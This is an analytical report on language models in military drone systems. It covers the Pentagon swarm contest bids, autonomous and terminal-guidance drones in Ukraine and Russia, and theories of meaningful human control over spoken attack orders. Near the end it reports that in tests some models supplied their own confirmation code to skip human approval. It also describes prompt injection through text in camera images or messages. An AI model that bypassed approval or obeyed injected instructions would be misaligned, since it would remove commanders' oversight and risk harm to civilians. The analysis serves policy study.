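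Anthropic entered a drone swarm contest while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes a plan to use Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones. The plan excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions. It included a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Anthropic declined to comment.

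According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Anthropic didn't think the work crossed its red line on fully autonomous weapons, partly because a human could still monitor and stop the system. A human can do that only while connected to the drones. According to the contest's guidance, the software might lose contact with its operator. If that happened, conventional code would have to end the mission or forbid attacks until contact returned. The account of Anthropic's proposal does not describe how it would have handled a lost connection.

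Google won a place in a Pentagon drone swarm contest and then withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, from records its journalists reviewed, that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reposts a longer version of the report, adds that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing" and that several employees on the project were disappointed. A spokesperson confirmed only that Google had decided "not to pursue a bid" to concentrate on work better suited to its models. The same report lists Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, among the companies the Pentagon picked.

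The contest made some defence officials uneasy. Several of Manson's sources thought it important that generative AI, which produces text or other content, only translate and not control the drones' behaviour. They worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. This limit is hard to reconcile with another aim of the contest. According to Breaking Defense, the software was supposed to adapt its plan to new information without asking for instructions. A language model could stay within the limit only if other software did the replanning.

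| System or bid | Stage | The language model's job | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems' controller | Demonstrated in live trials | Turns orders into commands, follows the mission, suggests actions | In-flight planner, with an operator who confirms |
| Scout AI's Fury | Demonstrated in a test strike | Divides an order among a ground vehicle and drones | In-flight planner, spread over several machines |
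| Two bids with OpenAI | Announced; selected for the contest | Turns commands into digital instructions | Front end |
| SpaceX and xAI's bid | Announced; selected for the contest | Undisclosed share of the entire project | Unknown |
| Anthropic's bid | Proposed; not selected | Translates intent and coordinates the fleet | Front end and probably in-flight planner |
| Google's bid | Selected, then withdrawn | Unknown | Unknown |

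### Swarms that may not use a language model

The same news reports cover other military swarm projects, not all of which are reported to use language models. On 8 January 2026, five days before the contest opened, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge. One drone led three others, which struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Breaking Defense credits the coordination to software from the defence company Auterion and mentions no language model.

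The accounts of who chose the tanks also differ. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The experiment resembles order A on Auterion's account but is closer to order B on the narrator's, and it may not be possible to tell from the video alone which is right.

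Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the Pentagon's digital and AI office has since picked 25 companies for another Swarm Forge event, including AeroVironment, Anduril and Lockheed Martin AI. Selection is not evidence that a company uses a language model in its drones.

Voice control is equally weak evidence of a language model, since it is older than language models. Primordial told Breaking Defense that it had field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. A field test is not regular use, and Breaking Defense's article does not specify what kind of software interprets the speech.

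### No published winner

The contest was due to last about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a summary of the announcement, mentions no winner, prize payment or follow-on contract. The department will publish the results when the contest ends. Until then, outsiders cannot tell which bids got through the sprints, whether any reached the targeting phases, or how often the software misinterpreted an order.

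In the announcement, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and the chief operating officer of an office called Project Agincourt, now speaks for the programme. He described the software as placing "the operator at the center of autonomous operations", almost the same words that Scout AI uses for Fury, and expected it to reduce the operator's workload. Reducing the workload conflicts with keeping the operator at the center if the work removed includes checking targets, but not if the software only takes over routine flying.

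Project Agincourt's leaders are also preparing a larger organisation for such systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they issued a memo with deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. The Pentagon is planning the command before it has published any results from the contest to build the software.

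## What has the war in Ukraine shown about human control of drones?

Ukraine and Russia have used partly autonomous drones daily in combat since 2025. Most of that autonomy is vision software that helps a drone navigate or stay locked on a target, and very little of it involves language. People still fly most drones by hand. Ukraine alone used more than 200,000 first-person-view drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. A pilot steers these small aircraft while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

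### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

A first-person-view drone normally depends on two radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries video back. A jammer floods the frequencies with noise, so the pilot cannot see or steer. Armies put jammers beside the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and air defences, so the link often fails just as the drone gets close. At long range, hills and the curvature of the Earth can also block the signal.

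Some drones in Ukraine unwind a fibre-optic cable that jammers can't affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones instead. But the cable's weight reduces range and payload. Terminal guidance avoids that weight by letting the drone finish its attack without a link to the pilot, so an army that chooses it over a cable gives up some human control for more range.

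The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), which draws on 18 months of visits to manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and jammers stopped two ordinary attack drones. A Ukrainian pilot called Lipa then tried a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

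1. Lipa flew the drone high over the village and turned a camera on the eastern side of one building.
2. His navigator, Bober, checked the picture and a digital map, and agreed that they had found the target.
3. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone began to descend by itself.
4. The radio link failed.
5. The software kept the building in view, corrected the drone's heading and speed, and flew it into an outside wall, where it exploded.

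Another drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether it had hurt any soldiers.

The human decision was complete at the third step. Two people had picked a particular building, for a reason they could state, and had checked it against a map. This is the same as order A, except that a switch replaced the sentence, and the US directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous. But after the link failed, Lipa and Bober could no longer reverse the decision.

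### Between the lock and the hit

How much can go wrong after a pilot hands over control depends partly on how long the drone flies alone. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The pilot places a cursor over an object on the screen and selects "pixel lock", and the module takes over the steering. Early versions worked from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres.

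At 110 kilometres an hour, roughly the top speed of a small attack drone, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes just over a minute. In a minute, a driver can climb out and surrender, or an ambulance can pull up beside the truck. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected, but they can do so only if they can see the target and still have a working link to the drone. The longer range helps the drone get past more jammers, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene.

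The New York Times watched a test in which an unarmed drone with an Underdog module chased a moving car for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. The test pilot, Janusz, was able to take back control just before impact because nobody was jamming his signal. At one point he turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the software briefly offered the van as a target. Pixel lock follows whatever object the pilot selects, so the pilot has to know what it is.

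The test was also easier than combat. It took place in daylight, at low speeds, with a single vehicle and no branches or power lines in the way. In traffic, or beside a row of parked trucks, the software might follow a vehicle the pilot did not choose.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, has a simpler target lock. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that follows a high-contrast moving object after the operator has locked onto it but does not classify the object. If the link failed and a bus then drove across the path of the chosen truck, the software could not distinguish the two vehicles by type.

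### What the Ukrainian systems can do

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision are in use against enemy targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants AI features on every front-line drone. These features include navigation without satellites and image stabilization, so the totals don't show how many drones can finish an attack on their own. NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, enough to equip the drones Ukraine used in about one week that year.

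Estimates differ on how much the software helps. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a smaller improvement in the success rate, from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. These can all be true if the first two estimates describe ordinary pilots under jamming and the technicians had in mind expert pilots with a good signal. Hit rates also measure only whether a drone reached its target, so a strike on a truck that the pilot misidentified would still count as a hit.

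The Hornet, a longer-range winged drone from Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, takes over part of the search as well. The Insider's *General AI* describes software that compares the camera image with reference pictures of equipment. It can pick out details such as a vehicle's size, the black number plates of the Russian military and the painted letters V and Z. The software ranks the possible targets and shows them to the operator, who only has to confirm.

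The operator may have to act quickly. According to The Insider, the Hornet locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) gives its striking speed as up to 200 kilometres an hour. At that top speed, the drone covers the distance in five to nine seconds.

Accounts differ on what the Hornet does if it loses contact with its operator. The Insider reports that it selects a target and attacks on its own, but gives no source. The military news site Trench Art reports that the software recognises military targets and can guide the drone to a hit after the operator loses contact, but does not make clear whether the operator has already approved the target. If the operator has, the attack resembles the one at Borysivka. If The Insider is right, losing the signal turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an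 autonomous one mid-flight, and Russian jamming can cause this.

### One pilot, many drones

An attack drone often takes more than 20 minutes to reach its final approach after launch, and a pilot usually flies only one at a time. This is too slow during a large Russian assault. Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one pilot launch dozens of drones, send them to a point on a map and keep them hovering there. In a training exercise that The New York Times attended, pilots were to take over the waiting drones and fly them by hand towards practice targets. Pasika automates the journey and leaves the choice of target and the attack to people.

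Swarm software, which the Ukrainian company Swarmer also develops, can time the strikes as well. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes a swarm in which the software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining munitions. The drones keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed. Even if a person has chosen the target, the number of attacks depends on how well the software assesses damage. It could stop early because smoke hides an intact truck, or keep bombing a wreck while people try to pull out the wounded.

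### Russian drones that may choose targets

If any drone in this war regularly chooses targets without a person, it is most likely Russia's V2U, a winged drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites a statement by Ukraine's military intelligence agency that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. The agency has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it has also examined captured ones.

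United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators could fly early versions of the V2U manually through a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. According to CSIS, the drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Without a communication link, a person cannot approve a target during flight. The V2U also carries a small Nvidia computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system.

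The missing radio is good evidence that nobody controls the later drones in flight. It is weaker evidence that they choose between targets, because a drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates or look for one particular building. CSIS bases the claim that they choose partly on the drones' behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. But this was before the versions without modems appeared, so the clearest evidence of target selection comes from drones that an operator could have redirected.

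Even video may not show whether a person or software was steering a drone. ZALA, which makes the Lancet, another Russian attack drone, said the upgraded model had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering than autonomous guidance. But a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job".

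| System | Reported figure | Who supplied it | Who or what picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog (Ukraine) | More than 50,000 modules delivered by the end of 2025 | The New York Times, with no source named | The pilot |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | More than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | The manufacturer's pamphlet; pilots report thousands more since | The pilot and navigator, in the Borysivka attack |
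| Hornet (Ukraine) | More than 10,000 used in three months of 2026 | An unnamed defence source, speaking to Janes | The operator, from the software's suggestions; disputed after the link fails |
| Molniya-2 (Russia) | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 | CSIS, from reported launches | The operator |
| Lancet (Russia) | About 400 launches in the same month | CSIS, from reported launches | The operator |
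| V2U (Russia) | Groups of two to seven drones | Ukrainian observers | Reportedly the drone |

The Hornet figure comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The disagreement about lost links is more pressing at that scale, because if even a small share of the munitions attacked without a person's approval, there would be many such attacks.

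### Parts that anyone can buy

Most of these drones contain ordinary civilian products. Ukrainian volunteers began by fitting explosives to hobby quadcopters, and Russian engineers built the first Molniya drones in garages for about $300 each. Ukrainian drones often run their attack software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a playing card.

Russia's V2U drone contains Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the module to students, developers and start-ups, and that it did not design it for military purposes (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). The Western drone companies Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. CSIS identified 705 AI-relevant components in captured Russian drones, and more than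 half came from companies headquartered in the United States.

The software is dual-use too. ZALA sells a civilian program called IRRA that looks for wildfires and faults in energy networks, and CSIS infers from the similar name that it is the same program as the Lancet's "Ira". The Irvine researchers connected language models to ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots that are free to download. CSIS counted only processors, memory and sensors, so its inventory doesn't show how many Russian drones use either autopilot.

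The person who assembles a drone makes the final decision about its safeguards. Nvidia can't build an approval step into a computer that it also sells for student projects. Starlink has more influence because its terminals need the company's network. The makers of the V2U could remove the operator by leaving out a modem. Many Ukrainian weapons allow human override, but The New York Times points out that they are cheap and that a capable programmer anywhere could copy and modify them.

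### Ukraine's policy and what operators do

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. As of March 2025, no law required this. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the CSIS studies, told GZERO Media that there was only a white paper, which had no legal force and was intended to avoid limiting military AI. She described the human in the loop as more of a safety measure than an ethical principle. If safety is the main reason for keeping a person in the loop, that reason weakens as the software becomes more reliable.

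Ukrainian officials have described their aims differently. In *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, by Gatopoulos and Arhirova, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said the goal was efficiency and not "100% autonomy". Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The Insider that only autonomous weapons could provide security, and compared them to nuclear weapons. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year. The ministry could adopt more autonomy without changing its policy if "the final decision" came to mean pressing a button to confirm what the software had found.

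At Borysivka, Lipa and Bober could base the final decision on a map, a report from another drone and the knowledge that the target would not move. Operators who attack vehicles on a road have less information. *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"), a 2026 report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone who praises the technology because an operator may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and has already drawn a square around it.

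Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The situation in this quotation may be worse, because a person who can't make out the object has nothing to check and can confirm the target only by trusting the square.

How far an operator should trust the software depends on how often it is wrong. The ministry reports that Avengers Labs, its platform for training recognition models, detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in drone video and needs 2.2 seconds for each item. The ministry does not report how many of the platform's detections are false, such as a civilian lorry marked as a military one, which is the error an operator's confirmation is supposed to catch. The public accounts also do not record how often operators reject a suggestion.

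### Language models in the war

There is little public evidence of language models being used in this war, and no confirmed case of one turning an operator's order into a drone task. Secrecy could partly explain this, but officials and companies on both sides have talked openly about their vision software.

The nearest candidate is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, which connects language models to an organisation's data. An operator types a question, and the platform proposes several courses of action with a forecast for each. Fedorov has confirmed that Ukraine uses Palantir's systems to help analyse and plan strikes deep inside Russia. The Insider describes AIP and these strikes in the same article, but does not report that Ukrainian forces use AIP for them. The benefits it lists for AIP are Palantir's own claims.

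Ukraine's military intelligence agency also runs a platform called PRISMA, which coordinates large numbers of long-range drones. It uses records of earlier raids to find gaps in Russian air defences and can process thousands of routes at once. Route planning doesn't require a language model. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA is built on Gotham, another Palantir product. Even if this is right, it wouldn't show that a language model gives the drones their tasks.

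Ukraine also plans to use AI in its headquarters. Ukrinform's *Integration of modern military command and control systems and AI agents urgent* (2026) quotes the deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, as saying that projects were under way but that people were still doing all the planning and data processing in command posts. The Star's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that Tsvok wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Such a system would advise the person who gives the order rather than translate the order for a drone.

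Russia appears to be further behind with language than with vision. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* draws on Russian military journals that rate technologies on a nine-point readiness scale. Image and sound processing is rated 6 to 9, while language processing is rated 1 to 3, which means early research. The armed forces had no certified language tools in operational use.

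Russian units may use software that has not been certified for military use, since they used the hiking app AlpineQuest and the gaming service Discord for years without waiting for military versions. CSIS expects civilian engineers to adapt commercial models informally, and Russian developers already work with open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A US Army publication, T2COM (2025), documents Russian networks using language models, but for disinformation abroad.

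### From pictures to words

Jamming would affect a language-model layer differently depending on where it runs. A front end on the operator's computer finishes its work before launch, so jamming can't interrupt it. An in-flight planner in a distant data centre would lose contact with the drone when the pilot does. A model on board could carry on, but it couldn't ask the operator to clarify an order, such as which bridge was meant. Jamming near a defended target is therefore likely to disable any safeguard that depends on asking a person, just when it is needed.

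The war also suggests that a confirmation step may not stay as thorough as its designers intend. Ukrainian engineers first automated the last few hundred metres of flight, and some have since automated navigation and part of the search for targets. Each change solved a problem for soldiers under attack. On the Hornet, the operator's role in choosing a target is now only to accept or refuse a suggestion. An army that adopted spoken orders to save time would have the same reason to shorten the step in which the operator checks the machine's interpretation.

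Hit rates from Ukraine can't be used as evidence about spoken orders. With pixel lock, the pilot puts a cursor on the object, so the pilot and the software start with the same target. A spoken description, such as Scout AI's order to destroy a blue truck, doesn't guarantee that the software will pick the target the speaker meant. Software that interprets spoken orders is also harder to test. Ukraine can train and check its recognition software on five million labelled battlefield frames, but there is no comparable public collection of soldiers' orders with a record of what each speaker meant.

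A general-purpose model that accepts images could make both kinds of error. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports a November 2026 test by the American company Vals AI, in which leading AI systems marked civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. The test used AI-generated images and is not a record of use in the war. In one comparison, the testers showed 14 systems the same picture with two prompts, one describing a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and the other presenting the picture as part of a computer game. The recognition software on a Ukrainian or Russian drone normally takes no such prompt.

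## Does control stay meaningful if a model only translates the order?

Supporters of language models in drone systems often describe the model's job as translation. Two bids in the Pentagon contest gave OpenAI's technology this role, and several defence officials wanted generative AI to go no further. The case for this arrangement comes down to a short argument:

1. A person decides to attack.
2. The model converts the person's words into machine instructions without adding a choice.
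3. A conversion that adds no choice takes away no control.

If all three statements are true, the person controls the attack as fully as someone who types in the coordinates. Programmers similarly rely on a compiler to turn their code into code that a processor can run, and nobody thinks they lose control of their software by doing so. Whether a spoken attack order works the same way depends on what control requires, and the people who have tried to define control disagree.

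### Information, timing and someone to answer

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, wrote for the diplomats who met in Geneva that year. They start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and, as Article 36 had already argued, pressing a button on a computer's cue doesn't count as control. From there they list what gives people more control over any technology:

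- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the setting in which it will work.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for what happens.

The paper describes technology as "a tool for translating user intent into outcomes", which a language-model layer does almost literally. To satisfy the list, the model would have to turn the same order into the same instructions each time, and the operator would need to be able to check how it had interpreted "vehicles". Roff and Moyes add that a weapon is predictable only in a setting that people understand, so users need guidance on where they may use it. For a general-purpose model, an army would have to write much of that guidance itself, including which kinds of order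 the model can interpret, with which maps, and how close to a village.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set a less demanding standard because they wanted a definition that would not outlaw weapons in uncontroversial use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see may have only seconds to decide and knows only what sensors and computers report, and the missile steers itself. They count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. They reject a rival proposal that commanders must be fully aware of everything in the target area, pointing out that people have fired weapons without such awareness since at least the catapult.

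Their own definition sets three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control.

On this account, a computer may stand between the person and the target, and nobody needs to be able to recall the missile, as long as trained operators know how it will behave. A language-model layer is harder to test than a missile, because testers can fire a missile in the conditions its makers intended but can't try every sentence an operator might say. Horowitz and Scharre also let operators rely on decisions that other people have made, since those people are then responsible for them. An operator can rely on an officer who has written down which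 vehicles count as targets, but if the model works that out afresh for each order, no other person has made the decision.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory from the philosophy of free will, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help an injured person, but if the phobia prevents it, the process doesn't respond to reasons. The paper extends this theory to processes that run partly through machines, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect, and arrives at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

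Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. One correct result is not enough, because the system must also be such that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. One example is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect the snow. It gave correct answers but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A language model could pass a test in a similar way. If every vehicle on the range is military, a model that interprets "vehicles" as "anything on wheels" makes no visible mistakes.

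Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Control fails, even though everyone means well, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

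A commercial model makes this split more likely. The engineers who know its weaknesses best work for a company that may never learn of a particular attack, and the operator may know mainly that the model usually understands what people say to it. To satisfy the tracing condition, an army would need at least one officer who has tried the model on many real orders, has seen it fail, and accepts responsibility for using it.

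A system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and can't blame the coin. Similarly, a commander who knows that a model guesses at unclear orders, and uses it anyway, is responsible for the guess. The attack is then traceable to the commander, but the system still fails to track what the commander wanted. Control also doesn't make an attack right, since a system can accurately carry out a commander's illegal intentions.

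### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that no single formula suits every weapon. They want people to keep three roles in any attack: being able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, being someone a court could hold responsible, and making the decisions that affect human lives. How closely people must be involved depends on the target, the setting and the weapon's abilities. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and the two running examples fit it as follows.

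| Level | Who does what | Which order fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Order A |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Order B, if the drone shows all the vehicles it finds and the operator picks |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Order B, if the drone shows one vehicle and waits |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Order B, if the operator watches over a working link |
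| 5 | A program selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand | Order B, if nobody can intervene after launch |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 3 could be enough for a target chosen at the planning stage, where the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. Level 4 could be enough for defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and the time were so narrow that each targeting decision still clearly came from a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini also name three abilities that make a weapon less predictable and require closer control: waiting in the air for targets, making decisions by learned rules, and working in a swarm. A group of drones with a language model could have all three.

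Two of their examples come close to orders A and B. In the first, an operator fires several missiles with the mission "Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks". The mission is so exact that the person still chooses the targets, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, which looks like level 5. In the second, an operator draws a box on a map, and a British Brimstone missile searches it and hits what it finds. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but conclude that the weapon appears to make the targeting decision. An early Brimstone that could work only this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

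Order B gives the operator less control than the Brimstone's box does, because software draws the boundary instead of the operator. The order also fits four of the five levels, since "hit any vehicles you find" doesn't specify whether the drone should ask first. A person chooses the level if it is a fixed setting that the model can't change, but if the model infers it from the operator's tone or wording, the model decides how much control the operator keeps. In the Irvine tests, some models requested a confirmation code and supplied it themselves, which is a good reason to prevent the model from changing this setting.

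Amoroso and Tamburrini also use a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that suits spoken orders well. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. A language model can prevent this kind of control without making an obvious error. Suppose "search the tree line north of the bridge" and "check the trees north of the bridge" produce different search areas. A commander who doesn't know this can't be confident what either order will do.

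### Control over a weapon's whole life

Like Trabucco, some writers look for control before the final order, when people design a weapon, buy it, train its users and plan a mission. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise enough control during planning. Roorda has argued similarly that NATO's targeting procedures, if commanders follow them, keep autonomous weapons under control even when no operator takes part in the attack.

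This view is the most favorable to a language-model layer, because if officers have already approved a list of targets and a zone, they have exercised control before the operator speaks, and the model only relays the remaining instructions. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that control at the planning stage works only for targets that planners know about and can put on a map. It does little for targets that turn up later, such as the vehicles in order B. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance, or hours in advance. But they doubt that today's procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge many things at once, including how the weapon performs on that particular battlefield and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

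Roff and Moyes also call for control before, during and after a weapon's use, but they don't let one stage replace another. People must apply their legal judgement to each attack, at the level of the units that carry it out, so neither a general's plan nor good engineering is enough.

Even so, the wider view shows where people could take some choices away from the model. Before a mission, an officer could define "vehicle" for that area, listing what the term includes and excludes, and ordinary code could enforce the definition. A person would then have made the choice in advance and could defend it. A model's general training can't replace that definition, because the company's staff did not have this army, war or tree line in mind.

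### Does the model add a choice?

The first premise holds for both orders, although in order B the person decides to attack a kind of object rather than a particular one. The second premise is doubtful.

Freestone (2026), a philosopher of autonomous systems, gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that control stays meaningful if a model only translates the order. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, compares ordinary language with programming languages. Designers of programming languages give each expression one meaning, and the programmer has to state everything the computer needs. Ordinary language leaves much of the meaning to context. Words such as "she", "those" and "here" have no definite meaning unless the listener shares the speaker's situation. A sentence can also have several meanings, and different sentences can mean the same thing.

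A problem arises when a model has to turn the first kind of language into the second. Freestone imagines someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The booking software needs an exact date and time, but the request leaves open which Wednesday the person means and how far from seven is acceptable. The agent has to ask or guess, and a guess may not match what the person intended.

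Order A, "hit the two trucks I marked on the map", mostly avoids this. The words "I" and "the map" depend on who is speaking and which map is open, but a drone system can have both pieces of information. If the map shows exactly two marks, the model only copies them, and a simple rule can check the copy. If two more marks are left over from yesterday, the model would have to choose two out of four, but the same rule could stop the order because the numbers don't match. Under these conditions the second premise is true. The model takes no control away from the operator, who could equally well have pressed a button next to the marks.

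Order B is different because it leaves out numbers the drone's instructions must contain. A four-sided search area, for example, has four corners with two coordinates each, so the instructions need eight numbers. "Search the tree line north of the bridge" contains none, so they have to come from a map database, an engineer's default or the model. A better model might pick numbers closer to what the commander had in mind, but it would still be choosing values the commander didn't specify.

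"Any vehicles" has the opposite problem, because the words cover more than the speaker means. Taken literally, they include ambulances, burnt-out wrecks and the army's own trucks. Freestone cites military research on such unspoken intentions, such as avoiding casualties during a mission, which people with the same education and background leave out because they all know them. To carry out order B as the commander meant it, the model has to supply the missing exceptions, and it may be unclear whether the order covers, for example, a civilian pickup with soldiers in the back.

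A defender of the argument can answer that many of these choices don't matter, since no one minds that the autopilot chooses speeds and rotor settings. That is fair, so the second premise should require only that the model not add a choice that affects who or what the drone may hit. Order A still meets this requirement, but Order B does not, because the boundary and the kind of vehicle both affect who or what the drone may hit.

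The defender might also say that the commander is content with any reasonable reading of the order. This can be true, for example, in an empty desert or on the high seas, where every sensible version of the search area may contain the same few military vehicles or vessels and no civilians. A commander who knows this loses very little by leaving the boundary to a model. But beside a bridge that farmers use, moving the boundary 300 metres north may bring a farmyard into the search area.

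The second premise also assumes that only the operator's words reach the model. Freestone points out that a language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so an attacker can hide instructions in material the model reads. This is called prompt injection. A front end that receives only the operator's sentence offers few openings for it, but an in-flight planner that also reads incoming messages or text in camera images might act on words that nobody in the chain of command spoke.

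The third premise also needs a small correction. Programmers trust a compiler because its rules are public and heavily tested. An operator has no such rules for a language model, and can confirm that it added nothing to the order only by checking its output. If nobody can tell a faithful conversion from an unfaithful one, the operator knows less than most of the accounts of control require, even when the conversion is faithful.

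Freestone concludes that the army should keep language models to low-stakes office work, such as summaries and translation, and avoid commercial models for anything sensitive. Freestone expects models to improve but ordinary language to stay as ambiguous as it is. This argument is persuasive for order B, because even a better model can't find eight numbers in a sentence that lacks them. It is less so for order A, where a few lines of ordinary code can catch the errors that matter.

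### Don't human subordinates interpret orders too?

A defender could give up the second premise and reply that subordinates have always had to interpret orders. A lieutenant who receives order B also has to work out which bridge and which vehicles, and nobody concludes that the captain has lost control of the attack. People sometimes misinterpret orders. Freestone mentions the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, in which British cavalry received a vague order about guns and attacked the wrong ones. A model might well interpret some orders more accurately than a tired lieutenant.

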